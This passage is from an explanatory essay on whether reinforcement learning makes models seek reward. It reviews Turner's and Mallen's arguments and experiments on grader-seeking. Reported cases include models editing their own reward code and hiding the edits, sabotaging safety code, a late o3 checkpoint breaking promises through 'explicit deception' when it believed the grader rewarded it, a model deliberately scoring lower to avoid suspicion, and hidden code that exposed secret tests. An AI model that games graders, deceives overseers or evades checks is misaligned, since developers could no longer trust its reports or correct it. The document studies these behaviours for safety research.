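Some systems fall in between. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches through possible moves but judges the resulting positions with a trained network. Turner says that the system as a whole isn't optimizing reward. That seems debatable, since the network judges positions by predicting whether the program will win, and the program is rewarded for winning.

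The writer Gwern Branwen objects that Turner's claim fits only a narrow and largely obsolete class of algorithms, and doesn't cover people or language models. In Branwen's view, a simple training method can produce a network that pursues reward in a sophisticated way. Branwen gives the example of a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever. If someone stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one forever. Branwen agrees that reward was not the network's target in this case.

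Suppose we use the same method, with frequent swaps, to train a network that has a memory and can see its past payouts. After training ends and its settings are frozen, the network makes about five losing pulls after a swap before it switches levers. It has learned to treat losses as evidence of a swap. For example, if the left lever pays 80% of the time normally and 20% of the time after a swap, a loss is four times as likely after a swap. If the odds of a recent swap start at 1 to 999, they rise to 256 to 999 after four losses and 1,024 to 999 after five, when switching becomes the better choice.

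The example shows that a network can contain a model of the world and a plan for getting reward even if the update rule that produced it contains neither. It doesn't show that the network is a reward optimizer by Turner's definition, because pulling levers has no purpose apart from the payout, and so the network never has to choose between finishing a task and getting reward.

Turner replied that Branwen had misunderstood the essay, and that its lesson applies beyond the model-free methods it analyzed. Branwen also says flatly that reward *is* the target for people and language models, citing how language models exploit flaws in their grading. This goes too far, because a model can learn a habit of exploiting flawed tests without ever thinking about reward, just as the robot can learn to run its press.

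Wei Dai, another reader, suggested how a desire for reward might develop. Suppose the agent's inputs include its reward as a number. A curious agent notices that the number depends on its actions and asks itself whether it should try to raise it. It answers no, but training then adjusts the network so that it answers yes, since this would bring more reward.

Pope answered that the algorithm can't do this because it strengthens only what the agent has tried and can't predict that a different answer would be rewarded. Another reader pointed out that if the network already has a slight tendency to pursue reward, and acting on it is rewarded, updates will strengthen it. Turner accepted this but thought earlier habits would leave little extra reward for the tendency to gain. A network that already gets its reward by habit learns very little from getting it again. In the two-action example, once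 the probability of running the press has reached 0.99, another rewarded run adds only 0.01 to θ₁. Turner's answer is a good one unless pursuing reward would bring in noticeably more than the habits do.

### Had anyone made the mistake?

Some researchers agreed with Turner but thought he had said little new. Two researchers who co-wrote the 2019 paper told him that it already contained the basic idea, and one of them wrote that most serious alignment researchers had understood the distinction by 2022. Eric Drexler had also written in 2019 that reinforcement learning systems are usually distinct from the agents they produce, and that rewards guide training but are not a source of value to those agents.

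Turner replied that the 2019 paper obscures what reward does to a network by repeatedly calling reward an "objective". He cited textbooks and surveys that say the agent's job is to maximize reward, and said he had believed this himself while writing a doctorate on reinforcement learning theory. One reader defended the textbooks, saying they describe what the learning algorithm is for. Turner later reread another author's earlier essay on the difference between utility and reward, and conceded that at least some people had understood the point.

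The 2019 paper deserves credit for the distinction between the training objective and the learned one. Turner described how reward changes a network with each update, and predicted that the learned objective usually won't be reward. The paper doesn't make that prediction, and people can accept the distinction while rejecting the prediction.

### The selection argument

Thousands of updates together might favor a reward-seeker even if no single update is designed to create one. Turner anticipated this argument in 2022 and gave two answers. First, evolution selected people for spreading their genes without giving them that goal, so selecting for reward doesn't have to produce a system that wants reward. Second, if the robot gets a point exactly when it makes a diamond, selecting for points equally selects for diamonds.

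The answer about diamonds requires the reward to match the task exactly, which it rarely does. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (December 2025), Alex Mallen developed the selection argument in more detail. His principle is that a motive gains influence over a system's behavior to the extent that the behavior it leads to causes training to strengthen it. He uses "motive" as a description of behavior, so a reward-seeking motive means only a tendency to favor actions that the system expects to bring reward. The argument that training will favor this motive needs five premises:

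1. Training strengthens motives that lead to rewarded actions.
2. The reward is imperfect, so a system that does what its builders intended misses some of it.
3. The system understands its training well enough to work out what will earn reward.
4. A desire for reward is useful in every training task, while narrower motives are useful only in some.
5. The system sometimes acts on a desire for reward already, which gives training something to strengthen.

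The first roughly describes policy-gradient training, though developers also test their models and discard or retrain those that behave badly. Because of these steps, which Mallen takes into account, the motive with the highest reward doesn't always survive.

Imperfect rewards are also easy to find. Suppose ten automatic tests grade a piece of code, and one is wrong. A correct program passes nine, but a system that wants the highest score can pass all ten by writing a program that gives the wrong answer the faulty test requires. Developers can reduce this system's advantage by changing their instructions instead of the tests, a technique called inoculation prompting. If they tell the system during training that it may do whatever passes the tests, an obedient system will also pass all ten. Training could also change the system's beliefs instead of its motive, so that it still wants to do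 what the developers want but wrongly thinks they want it to satisfy faulty tests.

Whether the system understands its training depends on the system. A program trained only on chess positions has no information about how it was trained, but a language model's training data includes a great deal of text about how companies train language models.

### Why one general motive might win

Mallen supports the premise about usefulness by comparing motives to what language models learn from text. Training on a document strengthens a model's memory of that document and its grasp of grammar. Grammar helps with every document, so training strengthens the grasp of grammar far more often than the memory of any one document. Similarly, when a system has no habits for a task but can work out what the grader will reward, a desire for reward can produce the rewarded action, and training can then strengthen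 that desire. This would happen with every new kind of task.

Mallen admits that training might not be varied enough for this to matter. If developers use only a few kinds of grading, a few narrow motives could together earn all the reward. He calls such a collection a kludge.

*Physics of RL*, a 2026 post, uses a mathematical toy model to examine how varied the training tasks would have to be for reward-seeking to win out. The model divides a system's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't, and either kind can reach perfect performance on every task. On a single task, reward-seeking wins if it starts out more effective and the alternative doesn't catch up quickly, or if it improves much faster. With many tasks, the outcome also depends on how far improvement on one task carries over to the others.

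If reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as task-specific skill does, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to prevail. Variety can make up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking. The number of tasks needed, plotted against that probability on logarithmic scales, is close to a straight line. So if a tenfold lower probability required three times as many tasks, a hundredfold lower one would require about nine times as many.

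The post calls some of these assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help the system do it when it is thinking about reward, so a robot would have to learn to run its press twice, once for each motive. One reader wondered whether reward-seeking might depend on ordinary skill, in which case the system would do better to develop the skill directly. The model helps identify what researchers would need to measure, but it isn't evidence about real networks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They found that a language model's tendency to side with the grader generally rose during training.

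Turner's arithmetic matters most for the premise about starting tendencies. With Geodesic's model, we can follow two motives through training. The average push on each motive is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward.

Suppose the diamond robot acts on a desire for diamonds 30% of the time and on a desire for points 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Acting on either desire earns a reward of 1, so the average reward is 0.4. The push on the desire for diamonds is 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18, and the push on the desire for points is 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06. After one step their probabilities are about 38% and 11%. Both have grown, but the desire for diamonds has gone from 3 times as likely as the desire for points to 3.4 times as likely. When two motives earn the same reward, training on average makes the more likely one even more likely relative to the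 other.

In another of Geodesic's cases, the honest approach works on 80% of tasks and a trick works on all of them. The same calculation, with a desire for diamonds that earns 0.8 and a desire for points that earns 1, gives the following pushes:

| Stage of training | Probability (diamonds, points) | Average reward | Push on desire for diamonds | Push on desire for points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
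| Early | 30%, 1% | 0.25 | +0.165 | +0.0075 |
| Late | 98%, 2% | 0.804 | −0.004 | +0.004 |

Early on, the desire for diamonds grows much faster, even though it earns less reward, because the robot acts on it much more often. Once the robot rarely fails, the desire for diamonds earns slightly less reward than average and begins to decline. In Geodesic's averaged model, the option with the highest reward always becomes dominant if training goes on long enough. In simulations that sample a limited number of attempts, as real training does, runs that start the same way can end differently.

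This helps to reconcile Turner and Mallen. Turner's account fits the early stages of training, when the habits a network starts with determine what it learns. Mallen's argument becomes stronger the longer training continues and the more reward a model misses by acting on honest motives. Mallen doesn't expect training to reach the maximum reward. He notes that many current models probably finish training without exploiting flaws that would have earned them more reward, because they never tried to. He also says that his account won't be much help if each stage of training depends heavily on the ones before it, as Turner's chiseling metaphor suggests.

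### Motives that earn the same reward

If the selection argument works, it applies to more than one motive. Mallen's follow-up, *Fitness-Seekers* (Redwood Research, January 2026), describes several motives that are about as simple as wanting reward and could do about as well in training. He calls the whole family fitness-seekers.

One of them is a desire for a high return on the present action. The return is the reward that arrives from that action onward, with later rewards discounted:

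Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. Language models usually receive one reward at the end of the task, so every action has the same return, and this motive leads to the same behavior as a desire for reward on the whole task. The two motives could lead to different behavior if the robot's last action earned one point but erased three that earlier actions had earned. A robot that wanted a high total would not take that action, but one that cared only about the return on its current action would.

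A system might instead want developers to keep and use it, which Mallen calls seeking influence in deployment. Such a system would normally work for reward too, since developers usually keep systems that score well. "Schemers" fall outside this family. They have some long-term goal and behave well in training so that they can pursue it later.

Mallen suggests telling some of these motives apart with what he calls an honest test. Developers give the system control of its own training in an isolated setting, where it can set its reward to the maximum. They also tell it, truthfully, that they may not deploy it if it misbehaves. The table applies idealized versions of the motives to the diamond robot.

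| What the robot wants | Ordinary training | Honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Diamonds, with no plans beyond the present task | Makes diamonds | No reason to change its reward |
| Reward on the present task | Makes diamonds while that pays best | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| A high return on its present action | The same | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| To remain in use | Makes diamonds so that its builders keep it | Leaves its reward alone |
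| A long-term goal that requires it to remain in use | Makes diamonds so that its builders keep it | Leaves its reward alone |

A real test would be less clear. A robot that wants reward may not believe the offer, for instance because it suspects that its builders will interrupt it and train it not to accept such offers again. If the builders train robots to pass such tests, they may select a robot that wants to remain in use.

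It is hard to say which of these motives training would favor. Mallen thinks schemers may be at a disadvantage because they need the extra thought that reward matters only as long as it serves their long-term goal. If that thought never affects what they do in training, it might fade. But there are many possible long-term goals and only a few ways to want reward, so training might still be more likely to produce a schemer. Commenters on *The behavioral selection model* objected that counting possible goals proves nothing without an account of which ones networks tend to learn. That seems right, since training produces networks that can add even though there are far more ways to get arithmetic wrong than right.

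Even a system that wanted reward might not have a fixed goal like AIXI's. AIXI maximizes total reward over its whole life, whereas the system Mallen describes wants a high score on its present task. He considers it unclear what such a system would do in ordinary use, when nobody is scoring it. It might act as though it were still in training, or other motives might take over. He also doubts that the motive would survive much reflection, partly because a system whose goal is limited to the present task has little reason to pass that goal on to its later self. If its builders proposed to retrain it tomorrow with a different reward, it would have little reason to object, provided it could still score well today.

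## Experiments on whether trained models pursue reward

Turner predicts that reward won't become a network's goal, and Mallen argues that training may select for a desire for reward. Both claims are about trained systems, so experiments can test them. Reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by a route its designers didn't intend, isn't enough to show that the system pursues reward, because it can do this without any idea of reward. In 2016, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly and crashing into targets for points instead of finishing the race. Circling had earned points, so training strengthened it. A language model could similarly learn to mark difficult tests as "skip" just because that worked before.

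Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (a group that tests AI models for deception) therefore distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking. A model seeks reward to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be whatever assigns the score in training, an examiner in a test, or a monitor in ordinary use. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it. A model can also seek reward without hacking, for example by working honestly because it expects the grader to check for honesty.

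To tell whether a model is seeking reward, researchers need to find out whether its behavior would change if it believed the grader rewarded something else. Suppose the diamond robot learns that its counter will now give points only for square diamonds, although its builders have asked for round ones. If it wants points, it will switch to square ones. If it wants to please its builders, it will make round ones. If it has only habits, it will keep making whatever it made before.

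### Three earlier experiments

Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It had learned to run right, which had always led to the reward, rather than to pursue the coin or the reward itself.

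This fits Turner's account well. But the agent saw only images of the game, so it could hardly have formed the goal of pleasing its grader, whereas a language model has enough information about training to form that goal.

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating, from flattering users about their political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the code that calculated its own reward, which it had not been trained to do. The model edited the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about 0.14%, and in 7 of these it also changed the tests that might have revealed the edit. A model trained only to be helpful never edited its reward in 100,000 attempts.

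Editing that code is much like reaching for the robot's counter, and the result shows that cheating can spread from flattery to tampering with the reward itself. But the model edited the code very rarely, even though the researchers had trained it to cheat. The edits also don't show that the model was pursuing reward, since a general habit of editing files to make results look better would have the same effect.

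In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic where those methods worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in situations where cheating earned no reward. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about hiding them. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

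A desire for a high score doesn't explain the sabotage, because nobody was rewarding it. The researchers also prevented most of the spread with inoculation prompting, which means telling the model that cheating was acceptable. The tricks earned the same reward with or without that instruction, but the training produced very different models. This supports Turner's view that the effect of a reward depends on the model's reasoning when it receives the reward.

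### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The simplest way to test for reward-seeking would be to tell a model what its grader wants and see whether it obeys. Højmark and colleagues tried this and found that capable models often suspect a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because that was what graders would reward. Its behavior looked like loyalty to users, but its reasoning was a clear case of reward-seeking. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training instead of instructions. Their method has four steps:

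1. Choose two ways of writing code that are equally good, such as putting text in single or double quotation marks.
2. Generate thousands of articles, memos and transcripts from a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style and another authority prefers the other.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents that swap the two preferences.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses a given style.

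Each copy learns from about 9,200 documents, half about the grader and half about the other authority. The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show an AI model acting on those preferences, so the copies have no example to imitate.

The grader gap is the difference between the two copies, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, define it in a shorter account of the work:

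Grader gap = rate(f | grader wants f, other authority wants not-f) − rate(f | grader wants not-f, other authority wants f)

f is one of the two styles, and the rate is the share of answers that use it. For the diamond robot, f could be cutting diamonds square. The first copy believes that the counter rewards square diamonds and that the builders want round ones, and the second copy believes the reverse.

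| What the robot is like | Square diamonds, first copy | Square diamonds, second copy | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It mostly wants points | 80% | 30% | +50 points |
| It mostly wants to please its builders | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| It has a habit that ignores both | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The team added the second authority because of a problem in early trials. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional EU law that required a certain style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with the law. Similarly, a model that learned only what the grader preferred might infer that users preferred it too, and adopt the style for their sake. Also stating in the documents that users want the opposite rules out this explanation.

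Højmark and colleagues set the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership, and against the fictional EU law, which served as a control because a model has little reason to care about it when writing code. They also set these three against one another. Besides quotation marks, they used two other style choices: whether to build a list with a one-line expression or a longer loop, and whether to handle errors gracefully or let the program stop.

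For most comparisons they convert each rate r to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), before subtracting, because a rate near 0% or 100% has little room to move. A nine-point rise from 50% to 59% takes the odds from 1 to about 1.4, while a nine-point rise from 90% to 99% takes them from 9 to 99.

### Checks on known cases

To test whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers first trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI has released for anyone to download and modify. They trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed which authority each version was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader followed the grader over users by 81 points.

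On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader. The researchers think the original model already leaned toward the grader and the new training didn't fully overcome that. This is plausible, since the training did move the model toward users. But it means that one version's preference for one authority over another is limited evidence of what its training did. The preference may also arise because the documents about one authority are more convincing than those about the other. Comparing two versions on the same documents is safer, because any such bias should affect both.

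Redwood Research supplied two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, for a comparison of this kind. It had trained both on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both had learned to cheat by changing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how strongly each model followed the grader's preference between one-line expressions and loops, averaged over the three opposing authorities.

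| Model | Original | After training that rewarded hacking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents didn't mention changing test files, so a narrow habit of changing them wouldn't explain why the models also became more willing to write loops to satisfy the grader. At least in gpt-oss-120b, learning to hack seems to have come with a broader interest in what the grader rewards. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about it more openly, which matches the difference in the gaps.

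The evidence from Kimi K2.5 is much weaker. On one of the four sets of tasks, its gaps after the hacking training were smaller or negative, though with wide margins of error. "OpenAI's leadership" is also an odd choice of authority for Kimi, since OpenAI didn't make it.

The public can use both of the original models. Before anyone trained them to hack, one leaned noticeably toward the grader and the other hardly did.

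### Growth during an o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for every combination of three style choices, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Some were ordinary exercises, while others put the code into a story, such as one in which the model could falsify a compliance report. Even in the stories, they measured only the style of the code.

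When the grader conflicted with users, leadership or the EU law, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly, on average, than earlier ones. For each of the three pairings, the researchers estimated the probability of a real increase from the first checkpoint to the last at almost exactly 1. The gaps among the other three authorities changed much less.

The increase was clear on short programming tasks but uncertain on a set of longer exercises, where the probability of an increase ranged from 60% to 81%. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

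The small changes in the other gaps don't rule out the possibility that later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents, because better memory alone could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the robot has always cared somewhat about its counter, and equally little about its builders and the law. If it gets better at remembering what the counter rewards, what its builders want and what the law requires, it will follow the counter more often, while the gap between its builders and the law will stay near zero.

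Later checkpoints did mention the documents more often. On the ten sets of tasks with stories, the share of answers that mentioned the documents' claims rose from about 1% to 11% among the fifth of answers with the longest reasoning. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model correctly recalled an authority's preference and made no mistakes about either authority. The grader gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7% for every pairing. This is a good reply to the objection, but it relies on very little data from the early checkpoint. At most 1.1% of that checkpoint's answers qualified on any of the ten sets, and on several sets none did.

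They also checked several simpler explanations. The growth remained when they compared answers with reasoning of similar length, and when they used plain differences in rates instead of log-odds. All four checkpoints could state the authorities' preferences accurately when asked directly. They haven't fully tested the explanation that programming is more closely related to the idea of a grader than to the idea of a company's leadership. If so, a model that thinks more about code might also think more about graders without caring more about them. They suggest testing this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely related to code, but haven't run that experiment.

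These measurements show that training for ability can increase reward-seeking, as Mallen's argument predicts. But they all come from one training run in one family of models. OpenAI also trained o3 further before releasing it, so they don't measure how strongly the released model seeks reward.

### Promises that depend on the grader

Quotation marks are a trivial matter, so Højmark and colleagues also tested whether a model's honesty depends on its grader. In one task, the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a program, but to get the access it needs, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use that tool. It can then finish the program only by breaking its promise.

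One copy of each checkpoint learned from documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned from documents in which these preferences are swapped. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
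|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. A model that cared mainly about what its developer wanted would have a negative gap, because it would break more promises when the leadership preferred a finished task. The late checkpoint did the opposite. In one transcript, it recalled that the leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that its answers usually pass or fail based on the tests. It described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out.

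Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing. This suggests that it may have already believed this, which would be reasonable after long training on tasks with automatic tests. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after training on either set of documents. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty made honesty more salient to it.

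A second test, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator, gave similar results. The early checkpoint's behavior depended only a little on what it believed the grader rewarded, while the late checkpoint's depended on it heavily.

The documents described situations similar to the promise scenario, so the models didn't have to generalize far from what they had learned. But this result is more worrying than the one about coding style, because a developer who saw the late checkpoint keep 91% of its promises might conclude that the model was honest, when it kept them only because it believed the grader was checking.

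These tests don't show why a model wants the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues count a robot as reward-seeking whether it wants points for their own sake or only so that its builders keep it in use, and the gap they measure would be the same in both cases.

A variation on their method might show whether the robot wants points for their own sake or wants to stay in use. One copy of the robot could learn that its score decides whether the builders keep it, and another that nobody will ever act on its score. Both copies would pursue points if the robot wanted them for their own sake, but only the first would if it wanted to stay in use.

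The tests also gave the models no chance to take over their reward, as an idealized reward maximizer would. The late checkpoint broke a promise in order to pass the tests, but this was still a way of doing what it predicted the grader would reward. The tests don't show whether it would have altered the score directly if it could, or pursued only a score that the grader gave.

### Models that think about their graders

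Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about graders. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least some transcripts, a model took such an action without mentioning the grader in its reasoning.

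In one of these tests, a user asks for a random odd number, and a stray block of data after the request describes a grader that rewards even numbers. The late checkpoint detected the block and answered 4, contrary to the user's request. These percentages come from situations that strongly encourage such behavior, so they shouldn't be read as rates for ordinary use.

Anthropic has looked for similar behavior in its own models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published with the model in May, reports that the model tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded. The effects on behavior seemed modest, but Anthropic considered the trend worth watching. Researchers there also used a monitor that reads a model's internal activity instead of its written reasoning. According to Højmark and colleagues, the monitor detected signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes that the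 model was aware of a grader, including some episodes in which the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

A model can be aware of a grader without working for its approval, just as a student can know that a teacher will mark her essay and still write what she thinks. The 5% figure therefore doesn't estimate how often the model seeks reward, but it does show that reading a model's written reasoning will miss some of its thinking about graders.

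Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, reports that the model's awareness of graders increased during training and was lower in settings that resembled ordinary use. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity associated with this awareness, the model communicated differently in coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues add that the intervention lowered the model's training reward.

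This is stronger evidence than the 5% figure, because it shows that thinking about the grader helped the model earn reward. Training could therefore reinforce that thinking, which is one of the conditions in Mallen's argument. But a change in how a model communicates is far less serious than a broken promise, and it may only mean that the model had learned to present its work the way graders like.

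An episode with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, is harder to dismiss as presentation. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A simple score maximizer would have taken the perfect score. The model was evidently also considering how a person might react, which fits the broad definition of a grader better than the narrow one that includes only the numerical score.

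Some hacking is also too elaborate to look like a habit. METR, an organization that tests AI models before release, found in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. A model needs some idea of how the grading works to cheat like this, but not to mark tests as "skip". This cheating still doesn't show what the model would do if it believed the grader rewarded something else.

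### Training a model to break its own rule

If reward can make a model care about its grader, developers might try to prevent this by first teaching the model not to game evaluations. Khursheed, Morris and Roger tested this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (November 2026) on gpt-oss-20b, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b. They wrote short constitutions for the model, each with a rule never to game an evaluation, and taught it the rules through documents, examples and rewards for following them. They then trained it on coding tasks in which cheating earned reward.

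The researchers measured cheating with programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so that no honest solution can pass. The original gpt-oss-20b cheated on 3% of one set of these problems before training on hackable tasks and 38% afterwards. The models that had learned the rule also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution during this training didn't reduce the cheating. Automatic monitors caught a smaller share of these models' cheating than of the original model's.

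But the rule persisted. In another test, the models did short writing tasks with an obvious way to game the scoring, such as a thank-you note that earns points for every use of a word like "grateful". The models with the rule still gamed the scoring less often than the original model did after the same training.

This looks more like a collection of habits than a single desire for reward. Training strengthened cheating on code, where cheating was rewarded, and left more of the rule intact in writing tasks, which were very different. Someone who thinks the models had become reward-seekers could answer that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others, as Højmark and colleagues allow. Khursheed and colleagues measured how often the models cheated, but did not test whether different beliefs about the grader would have changed their behavior. One could test this by training two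 copies of each model on documents with opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then checking whether each copy cheats in the way its documents say is rewarded.
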